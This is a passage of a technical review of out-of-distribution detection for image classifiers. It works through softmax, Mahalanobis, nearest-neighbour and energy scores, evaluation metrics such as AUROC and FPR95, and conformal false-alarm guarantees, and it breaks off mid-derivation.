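# Out-of-distribution detection: heuristic scores and formal guarantees

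## The task, the score and three possible guarantees

Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises certain skin lesions. In a clinic, it may receive a photograph of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and it will still return one of the diagnoses it was trained to give. A detector running alongside the network should flag that photograph for a doctor to check. Most detectors compute a number for each input and compare it with a threshold. Hundreds of papers propose ways to compute this number, mostly on heuristic grounds. Fewer papers study what can be proved about the resulting decisions.

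### Why a classifier labels every input

The last hidden layer of a neural classifier holds a vector of numbers for each input, the features. A final layer turns the features into one unnormalised score per known class, and these class scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

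These probabilities always add up to 1 across the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) attributed much of the problem to this constraint and proposed a replacement that drops it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the picture contains something that usually indicates a dog, the logits might be 4 for dog and 1 for cat, and the softmax would then give "dog" a probability of about 95%. Logits of −6 and −9 would give the same probability, because only the gap between them matters. The probability therefore measures only how well one class fits relative to the other, and it can be high even when neither fits.

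Real networks also make confident predictions on inputs unlike their training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and measured an average confidence of 91%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that such high confidence is almost inevitable for ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks compute piecewise linear functions, so along a straight line leading away from the data, the logits eventually change at a constant rate. The gap between the largest logit and the rest almost always keeps widening, and the softmax turns a wide gap into near-certainty.

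Statisticians have studied anomalies and outliers for decades, but the deep-learning version of the problem dates from 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei and colleagues called for robustness to changes in the input distribution. They observed that a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but is often still highly confident. They wanted a better way to detect such failures and, ultimately, "statistical assurances about how often they'll happen".

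Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper followed in October and, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". Its method is simple: take the largest softmax probability and treat low values as suspicious. This works better than the 91% figure suggests, because a score can rank inputs fairly well even if it measures confidence poorly. Confidence on noise was high, but a random real digit had higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time.

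### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from any other. This definition is awkward to apply because two different distributions can overlap, so some inputs could plausibly come from either. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite that later papers treat as standard, uses a stricter definition. A distribution counts as OOD only if some region contains nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Pictures of cars, for example, are OOD in this sense relative to a dataset of labelled animal pictures.

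Two kinds of distribution shift matter most here. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, while a covariate shift changes the appearance of classes that were present. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes and illustrates them with a recognition system that encounters a bicycle for the first time and one that has to work at night.

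Most research on OOD detection concerns semantic shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this is because people usually want a classifier to cope with a change of appearance, whereas a new class leaves it with no correct answer. They allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where it may be wiser to refuse anything that departs from the training data. Zhang and colleagues follow the majority and count a blurred dog as ID because "dog" is still the right label, even though blurred pictures have a different distribution from sharp ones. A good benchmark result is therefore usually evidence that a method can detect new classes, but only weak evidence that it can detect the effects of fog or a worn-out sensor.

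Under covariate shift, it is also hard to say where inputs become OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As the brightness factor rose from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but these figures do not show which step crosses the boundary. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a safety monitor should look for wrong predictions directly, since a classifier gets some OOD inputs right and some ID inputs wrong. That is a fair objection to relying on OOD detection alone for safety. For new classes, though, detecting OOD inputs is largely the same as detecting errors, because every prediction on an unknown class is wrong.

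Researchers further divide OOD inputs by difficulty into near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other everyday objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. Few objects resemble none of ImageNet's thousand classes, so for ImageNet they sort the datasets by how badly existing detectors do on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping. Because near-OOD on ImageNet is partly defined by difficulty, the finding that detectors do worse on near-OOD ImageNet data is true by construction.

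### Ten scores worked by hand

Write $s(x)$ for the OOD score of an input $x$, with higher values for inputs less like the training data. The detector flags $x$ as OOD when $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold, and otherwise accepts it as ID. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline fits this form with $s(x) = -\max_k p_k$. Here are ten invented scores, five from ID inputs and five from OOD inputs:

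| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

With a threshold of 6.5, the detector flags the four highest scores. The 8 belongs to an ID input, so it is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is one in five, or 20%. The detector misses the OOD inputs with scores 4 and 6, so the miss rate is 40%. Its power, the share of OOD inputs that it flags, is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch every OOD input but add a second false alarm.

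AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows detectors to be compared without choosing a threshold. The curve plots power against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. The table has 25 such pairs. The OOD score of 4 is higher than three ID scores, the 6 and the 7 are each higher than four, and the 9 and the 10 are each higher than all five. The OOD score is therefore higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for chance.

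FPR95 instead uses a single demanding threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold must be 8. It then also accepts the OOD inputs with scores 4, 6 and 7, which makes FPR95 60%. Despite its respectable AUROC of 84%, this detector accepts most OOD inputs when false alarms have to be rare.

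Ten scores are too few to estimate a rate reliably. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark with only 655 OOD images, calculates the sampling error for a set of that size. If the $n$ images are independent draws and the true rate is $p$, the measured rate has variance $p(1-p)/n$. At $n = 655$, this gives a 95% margin of error below 3.9 percentage points for any $p$.

### Two different quantities called FPR95

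FPR stands for "false positive rate", and papers disagree about which class is positive. If ID is positive, a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, which is the definition used above. If OOD is positive, the threshold has to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags. On the ten scores, catching at least 95% of the OOD inputs means flagging every score of 4 or higher. That includes the ID scores 5 and 8, so the "FPR95" is 40% instead of 60%. One figure can't be converted into the other because they describe different points on the curve.

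Two well-known papers show how easy the confusion is. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports 34.7% for the softmax baseline on a CIFAR-10 network. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports 34.9% for the same baseline, also trained on CIFAR-10. The two figures are close only by coincidence, because they measure different errors. The first is the share of images from one foreign dataset that the detector accepted, and the second is the share of CIFAR-10 images that raised a false alarm, averaged over several foreign datasets.

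Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out the mismatch in 2023 and found papers that never state their choice. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two versions without explanation. Papers still differ on this: *Fi-ImageNet-1k* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat ID as positive, while *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, treats OOD as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

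### Three promises

All these figures measure how a detector performed on particular test data, whereas a guarantee covers inputs nobody has seen yet. People who ask for a "reliable" detector may mean any of three guarantees.

The false-alarm promise limits how often the detector flags normal inputs. With $P_{\text{ID}}$ for the training distribution and $\alpha$ for a tolerated rate such as 5%, it reads:

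$$\Pr_{X \sim P_{\text{ID}}}\big(s(X) > \tau\big) \le \alpha$$

The miss promise limits how often an unfamiliar input gets through. Here $Q$ is a distribution of OOD inputs and $\beta$ is the tolerated miss rate:

$$\Pr_{X \sim Q}\big(s(X) \le \tau\big) \le \beta$$

The coverage promise concerns the model's answer rather than the flag. Instead of one label the model returns a set $C(X)$ of labels, say "cat or dog", and the set has to contain the true label $Y$ with high probability:

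$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The false-alarm promise does not guarantee that a detector can tell OOD inputs from ID inputs. That ability depends entirely on the score. Suppose the computer ignores the input, draws $s(x)$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and flags the input if $s(x)$ is above 0.95. In the long run, this detector flags exactly 5% of ID inputs, so the promise holds with $\alpha = 0.05$, with no assumption about the images or the network. But it also flags only 5% of OOD inputs. Its AUROC is 50% and its FPR95 is 95%, the value that *OOD-RL-Bench* lists for an uninformative detector.

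A detector can also keep the miss promise in a useless way, by flagging everything. Keeping it at a tolerable false-alarm rate is much harder, because the miss rate depends on $Q$, and nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 models, ODIN (Liang and colleagues' refinement of the softmax baseline) and SNGP (a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer). They fixed one threshold for each so that it flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. ODIN then missed 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, but 50.9% of house numbers. SNGP missed 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet images and only 5.0% of the house numbers. ODIN's miss rate thus varied roughly twelvefold at the same false-alarm rate. A miss rate means very little unless $Q$ is specified. Any guarantee has to state which distributions $Q$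 it covers, and for some distributions a guarantee is provably impossible.

Coverage requires the set of predicted labels to contain the true one, which is impossible if the network doesn't know that label. When the cat-and-dog network is shown the aeroplane, even the full set "cat or dog" fails. Coverage at least makes sense as a goal for a dog photographed at night, because the right label is available.

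### The calibration set and exchangeability

Training data are a poor basis for choosing a threshold $\tau$ that meets the false-alarm guarantee. The network has already been fitted to its training inputs, so their scores tend to look more typical of ID data than the scores of new ID inputs do, and a threshold based on them would raise too many false alarms. The usual remedy is to set $\tau$ using the trained network's scores on a calibration set, a batch of ID examples kept out of training.

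That works only if the calibration examples resemble the inputs that come later. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Suppose there are 19 calibration inputs and one new ID input. If the twenty are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new input has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, ignoring ties. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from such ranks, uses this to give the false-alarm guarantee for any score, including the random one. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, as Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, but exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition.

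Exchangeability easily fails in practice. If an engineer calibrates a street camera on daytime pictures and leaves it running after dark, the night pictures are not exchangeable with the calibration set, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary cars can rise far above 5%. The standard proof of coverage also assumes exchangeability, in this case of input-label pairs, so it does not apply to the inputs that an OOD detector is meant to find. Exchangeability with ID data does not support a guarantee on the miss rate, because a calibration set of normal inputs contains no information about $Q$.

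## Scores based on distance from the training data

A calibration set can limit false alarms for any score, even a random one, but how well a detector finds OOD inputs depends on the score itself. Distance is the most direct candidate, since an input unlike the training data should lie far from it. Detectors measure distance between feature vectors rather than raw pixels, because shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels but barely affects its content. A Mahalanobis score compares the input with a statistical summary of each class, while a nearest-neighbour score compares it with individual training examples.

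### The Mahalanobis score

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applies the Mahalanobis distance to the features of trained classifiers, without retraining them. Let $z$ be the feature vector of an input $x$, and $d$ the number of features.

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class $c$. This gives the class mean $\mu_c$.
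2. Subtract from each training vector $z_i$ the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all $N$ differences. The matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

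Suppose a class has two features with mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix diag(4, 0.25), so the features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean to a point $(a, b)$ is $a^2/4 + b^2/0.25$, so (4, 0) scores 4 and (0, 2) scores 16. Euclidean distance would reverse the order, because (4, 0) is 4 units from the mean and (0, 2) is only 2. But (4, 0) is two standard deviations out, while (0, 2) is four. Adding a second class with mean (10, 0) and the same covariance changes neither score, because the score is the minimum over classes and both points are still closer to the first class. For example, (4, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from the new mean, so its minimum is still 4.

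The justification for the Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of every class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance. The class probabilities given $z$ are then exactly a softmax of linear functions of $z$, as in an ordinary classifier. The density of class $c$ at $z$ is proportional to $e^{-D_c/2}$, where $D_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from $z$ to $\mu_c$. Expanding $D_c$ gives a term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels from the softmax probabilities. The Mahalanobis score keeps this term, so it can be high for an input that is far from every class.

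Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a network with a softmax output can have features with many other distributions. As evidence that the features are Gaussian, Lee and colleagues reported that assigning each image to the nearest class mean is about as accurate as using the softmax. This shows that the class means are in sensible places, but it is much weaker evidence of how the features spread around those means, which is what a detector depends on.

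Their full method also nudged each input towards its closest class before scoring it, and combined scores from several layers. On a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as OOD inputs, these additions cut FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since mostly gone back to using the last hidden layer alone. *TrustMix* (2026) still combines layers, averaging the distance over successive blocks of the network, and reports a better OOD signal in deep models than the last layer gives.

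### The nearest-neighbour score

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian model. Their method stores the features of the training images, scales each vector to length 1, does the same to the new input, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector:

$$s(x) = \lVert \tilde z - \tilde z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \tilde z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

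On an ImageNet model, scaling the feature vectors to length 1 lowered the average FPR95 by 61 percentage points. In the networks studied, ID images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and two long vectors can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. Suppose two ID vectors have length 10 and are 60° apart. The distance between them is 10. An OOD vector of length 4 at 70° from one of them is only about 9.4 away from it, which is closer than the other ID vector. After scaling, the ID vector is closer, at a distance of 1.00 compared with 1.15 for the OOD vector.

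The choice of $k$ is a compromise. With $k=1$, one odd training image can make an unfamiliar input look familiar. If $k$ exceeds the size of a class, the $k$-th neighbour of a normal input must come from another class. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and settled on 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet, where a class has about 1,300 training images. When they kept only a random 1% of the ImageNet features, the best $k$ fell to 10, so the best $k$ seems to be a fraction of the data rather than a fixed count.

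They also ran a formal test of normality on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian model. With large classes, such a test will reject normality even when the departures from it are slight, so the result doesn't show how much harm the departures do.

### Two repairs to the Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score adds up a contribution from every direction in feature space. Along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the squared distance is

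$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $l_j$ is the input's deviation from the class mean along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training features there. For a normal input each term averages 1. With 1,024 features the sum averages 1,024, and if the features are Gaussian its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2d}$, about 45. An input that is five standard deviations out in a single direction adds only about 25. Ordinary variation in the other 1,023 directions can easily hide it.

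Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found something like this in a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 images. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the rest they looked like ID images, and those directions made up much of the total. The proposed fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features regardless of class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtracts the distance to it:

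$$s(x) = \min_c\big[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big] - (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

In directions where all classes have the same mean and spread, the two Gaussians are identical and their contributions cancel. In directions where the class means differ, the overall variance exceeds the variance within a class, so the subtracted term is smaller and a deviation still affects the score. AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1% in this experiment. But if an input is unusual only in a direction the classes share, the subtraction cancels that deviation too, however large it is.

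The repair also matters less after fine-tuning (further training on the task at hand). With a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained only on other data, the relative score raised AUROC on the same pair of datasets from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain score reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't help separate classes, so the subtraction would have little effect.

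Müller and Hein attribute the problem to the length of the feature vectors instead. A shared Gaussian model implies that lengths within a class are nearly constant when there are many features. In a SwinV2 transformer, they varied far more than the model implies, and the spread differed between classes. Images with longer feature vectors got higher OOD scores, whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-colour images often went undetected because they activate the network weakly and so have short vectors.

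Their version, which later papers call MDS++, scales every feature vector to length 1 before estimating the means and the covariance. This lowered FPR95 for 41 of 44 ImageNet models, with an average reduction of 7.6 points across all 44. Before scaling, the SwinV2 model failed 10 of 17 simple tests with noise and synthetic pictures by accepting more than 10% of the images, and after scaling it passed all 17. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with a particular recipe of augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts, so scaling had little to correct and removed some useful information. This pattern is better evidence than the average gain that the problem lies in feature lengths that don't fit the Gaussian model.

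### Covariance and neighbours in high dimensions

A covariance matrix for $d$ features has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries to estimate, or about 2.1 million for the 2,048 features of the image network ResNet-50. Computing the score requires inverting this matrix, which magnifies errors in the smallest eigenvalues. In the two-feature example, estimating the second variance as 0.125 instead of 0.25 would double the score of (0, 2) from 16 to 32. If there are fewer training images than features, some eigenvalues are zero and the matrix has no inverse. The relative variant requires estimating two such matrices, and *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it also weakens in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

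How much this matters depends on the amount of data. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) attributes the failures of Mahalanobis scores to "covariance collapse", but one of its own experiments suggests that this plays a limited role on ImageNet. Cutting the full training set to about 13 images per class lowered the AUROC of MDS++ on ResNet-50 only from 83.9% to 82.5%. The reduced set still had about 12,800 images for 2,048 features. The problem would be much worse for a hospital with a few hundred scans.

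Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the matrix but have a problem of their own, hubness. In high-dimensional data a few points, the hubs, appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, while many points are nobody's neighbour. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain the Gaussian case with Pythagoras' theorem. Two independent vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so

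$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \approx \lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2.$$

Suppose most points have a squared length of about 1,000 and one has 900. Its squared distance to a typical point is about 1,900, compared with 2,000 between two typical points. Because it is slightly closer to the centre, it is a likely neighbour for almost every point, which can include an OOD input that does not resemble it.

Salvy and colleagues, who wanted to evaluate image generators, measured the effect in the features of several image models. It was mildest for ImageNet in DINOv2, a model trained without labels. The top 1% of points appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours 4.4 times as often as the average point, and 10% of points appeared in no list. For DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, the figures were 8.0 times and 20%. Scaling vectors to length 1 puts every point at the same distance from the origin, but hubs can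 still form wherever the data are dense. On average across all their datasets and models, scaling reduced the ratio for the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0 and the share of points that appeared in no list from 20% to 12%.

Yang, Kim and Bahk blame hubness for a sharp drop in the nearest-neighbour score's performance on a vision transformer. The AUROC was 77.8% with all the ImageNet training data, 37.0% with a tenth of it and 44.8% with a hundredth. A value below 50% means that the score tended to rate OOD images as closer to the training data than ID images. Hubness is probably only part of the explanation, because it is a property of the distribution that more data doesn't remove, yet using the full training set largely fixed the problem. Sun and colleagues reduced $k$ in proportion to the data and lost no performance on a ResNet-50 when they kept only 1%.

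### The same score on different networks

These formulas use only the features a network computes from an image. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025, revised March 2026), Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz examined how much the choice of network matters. They compared 22 publicly available vision transformers that differed in size, pretraining data and fine-tuning. For each one, they estimated the class means and the shared covariance from ImageNet's training images, then measured how well the scores separated ImageNet's validation images from five OOD datasets.

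The plain Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 25.3% on the best network and 56.5% on the worst, an EVA02 model. The relative score narrowed the range to 26.9% to 45.0%, mostly by lowering FPR95 for networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's thousand classes. It reduced the EVA02 model's FPR95 to 36.7% but raised DINOv2's from 33.8% to 41.4%. Classification accuracy did not predict these results. With the plain score, a BEiTv2 model with 85.1% accuracy had an FPR95 of 43.6%, while a ViT with 78.5% accuracy had 35.7%.

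Scaling features to length 1 helped on average but hurt that same ViT, which belongs to the family of exceptions Müller and Hein had identified. The study also complicates Ren and colleagues' account of which directions matter. On one ViT, most of the useful signal came from the directions with the smallest variance, which had mainly added noise in the CIFAR-100 network. Always discarding such directions would therefore improve detection for some networks and worsen it for others.

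Janiak and colleagues then tried to predict the result from the ID features by multiplying two numbers. The first, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many directions the data vary in around a typical point. The second measures how steeply the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance fall off. Networks with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95 for every Mahalanobis variant.

They used the same product to adjust the features, replacing $z$ with

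$$\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged, $\beta=1$ gives MDS++, and other values shrink or stretch the features' lengths while preserving their directions. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD datasets. Because future OOD inputs aren't available for tuning, the paper chooses $\beta$ from ID data, at the most pronounced turning point of the product as $\beta$ varies. Over 21 networks, average FPR95 was 40.4% with no scaling, 37.6% with $\beta=1$ and 37.2% with the chosen $\beta$, so $\beta=1$ already gives nearly all the gain. The theory behind the selection rule is also incomplete. Across networks, a low product goes with good detection, yet within a network the rule usually picks the $\beta$ where the product is highest. The paper acknowledges that the pattern across networks need not determine the pattern within one.

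### When distance is a test of membership

Under the Gaussian model a Mahalanobis score would have an exact meaning. If the features of each class really were Gaussian with a known shared covariance, the squared distance of an ID input from its own class mean would follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For two features, the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. An ID input would score 4 or more at most 13.5% of the time, and 16 or more at most 0.03% of the time, so a threshold of 5.99 would keep false alarms to 5%. (The rates are upper limits because another class mean may be closer.)

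This calculation is inaccurate for real features. Müller and Hein found that they have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so extreme distances are more common among ID inputs than the formula predicts. Scaling the features to a fixed length brings them closer to a Gaussian, but vectors on a sphere can't follow one exactly. Nearest-neighbour distance has no comparable formula unless the ID density is known. However, it can be used to estimate that density, because a large distance to the $k$-th neighbour means that few training points lie nearby. The estimate converges to the true density if $k$ grows with the number of training examples but the ratio of $k$ to that number tends to zero.

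Even a perfect estimate of the ID feature density $p(z)$ doesn't determine the best detector, which also depends on the OOD feature density $q(z)$. For a given false-alarm rate, the most powerful detector flags the inputs with the highest ratio $q(z)/p(z)$. Ranking inputs by low $p(z)$ alone gives the same order if $q$ is constant, meaning that OOD inputs are spread evenly over feature space. Sun and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theorem that the nearest-neighbour rule matches an estimated optimal classifier. They assume that OOD features are equally likely wherever the ID density is low and never occur where it is high. The relative Mahalanobis score replaces the constant $q$ with a Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Each choice is a guess about unseen inputs, because training a network to distinguish cats from dogs doesn't determine where it maps aeroplanes in feature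 space.

A distance threshold therefore doesn't determine the false-alarm rate by itself. A score of 16 is extreme with two features but very low with 1,024, where a normal input scores about 1,024. The false-alarm rate has to be estimated from calibration examples, and even then a rate of 5% is an average over classes whose rates can differ widely. On SwinV2, the ImageNet test images that Müller and Hein's detector wrongly flagged came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes with the plain score and 728 with scaling. If every class had the same 5% false-alarm rate and 50 test images, about 920 classes would have had at least one false alarm.

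## Energy and other scores from the classifier's outputs

A score computed from the logits needs only the trained network, whereas a distance score also needs class means, a covariance matrix or stored features from the training data. A logit-based score therefore takes little extra computation, but it can use only the information contained in one number per class. The oldest score of this kind is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the negative of the largest softmax probability, and the best-known alternative is energy.

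### From softmax probability to energy

Write $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ for the logits, since $z$ now stands for the feature vector. The energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k}$$

The sum is the denominator of the softmax. Large logits give a low energy, so energy already has the right sign for an OOD score.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for the softmax probability. The two are closely related:

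$$\log \max_k p_k = \ell_{\max} - \log\sum_{k} e^{\ell_k} = \ell_{\max} + E(x)$$

For ID inputs, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. Using energy alone avoids this cancellation. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a largest probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Likewise, the cat-and-dog network's logits (4, 1) and (−6, −9) give the same probabilities but energies of −4.05 and 5.95.

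Energy is also close to a simpler score, the negative of the largest logit. The two differ by $\log \max_k p_k$, which is at most $\log K$ in size, or about 2.3 for ten classes. The difference is larger for ambiguous inputs. Logits (10, 2, 1) give a largest probability of 99.95% and an energy of −10.0, while (10, 10, 1) give 50% and −10.7. A picture that fits two known classes equally well therefore gets a suspicious score from a softmax detector but not from an energy detector. Energy does better here, because doubt between known labels is not evidence of a new class. Li and colleagues argue, however, that uncertainty-based scores in general confuse such doubt with novelty.

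### Energy with and without auxiliary outliers

In their main test, Liu and colleagues evaluated a WideResNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 against six OOD datasets, including textures, scenery and house numbers. Using energy instead of softmax probability, with no retraining, cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 91.9%, but AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. Energy therefore helped mainly at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and improved the overall ranking of ID above OOD images much less. On CIFAR-100, energy lowered FPR95 from 80.4% to 73.6%, but a tuned Mahalanobis score did better, at 54.0%.

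The paper also fine-tuned the network on auxiliary outliers, unlabelled images that stand in for the OOD inputs of the future. They came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removal of any that appear in the CIFAR datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues' Outlier Exposure had already trained networks to spread their probability evenly over the classes when given such images. Liu and colleagues instead added a penalty on the energies to the classification loss:

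$$\max\big(0,\, E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}}\big)^2 + \max\big(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}})\big)^2$$

The first term pushes the energy of training images below a margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second pushes the energy of outliers above a higher margin $m_{\text{out}}$. On CIFAR-10 the average FPR95 fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100 it was 47.6%, compared with 58.1% for Outlier Exposure. Classification error changed by at most about half a percentage point on both datasets.

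Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what this training would produce in the ideal case. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ came from the training data rather than from the auxiliary outliers. The energy that minimises the expected penalty is a weighted average of the margins:

$$E^*(x) = \pi(x)\, m_{\text{in}} + \big(1-\pi(x)\big)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

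With margins of −20 and −5, an input that has an 80% chance of being a training image would get an energy of −17. Ranking inputs by this energy is equivalent to ranking them by $\pi(x)$, so the ideal detector is a binary classifier that separates training images from the auxiliary ones. The 3.3% therefore mostly reflects how well the distinction between CIFAR-10 and a huge, varied web collection carries over to six other datasets. Several such methods performed similarly when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in the same way, so energy's lead over Outlier Exposure may come more from training details than from the score.

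When no suitable outliers are available, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, generate them in feature space. They start from the centre of the ID features, move along directions in which those features barely vary, and stop where the Mahalanobis score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores on a calibration set. These points are unusual but not trivially easy to recognise, and the network learns to separate their energies from those of real features. The main experiments still use ordinary energy at test time, which the paper describes as a simple heuristic with no formal guarantee on new inputs.

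### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues' theoretical case for energy is that it tracks the density of the data. Any energy function defines a density

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx,$$

provided that $Z$ is finite. Since $Z$ is the same for every input, the inputs with the highest energy have the lowest density. The paper concludes that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

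The flaw is that the formula defines *a* density, and nothing in ordinary training makes it resemble the density of the training data. A standard classifier learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for an input with true label $y$ is

$$-\log p_y = -\ell_y + \log\sum_k e^{\ell_k}.$$

Adding any function $c(x)$ to all the logits lowers the first term of the loss by $c(x)$ and raises the second by the same amount, so the loss stays the same. The energy, however, becomes $E(x) - c(x)$.

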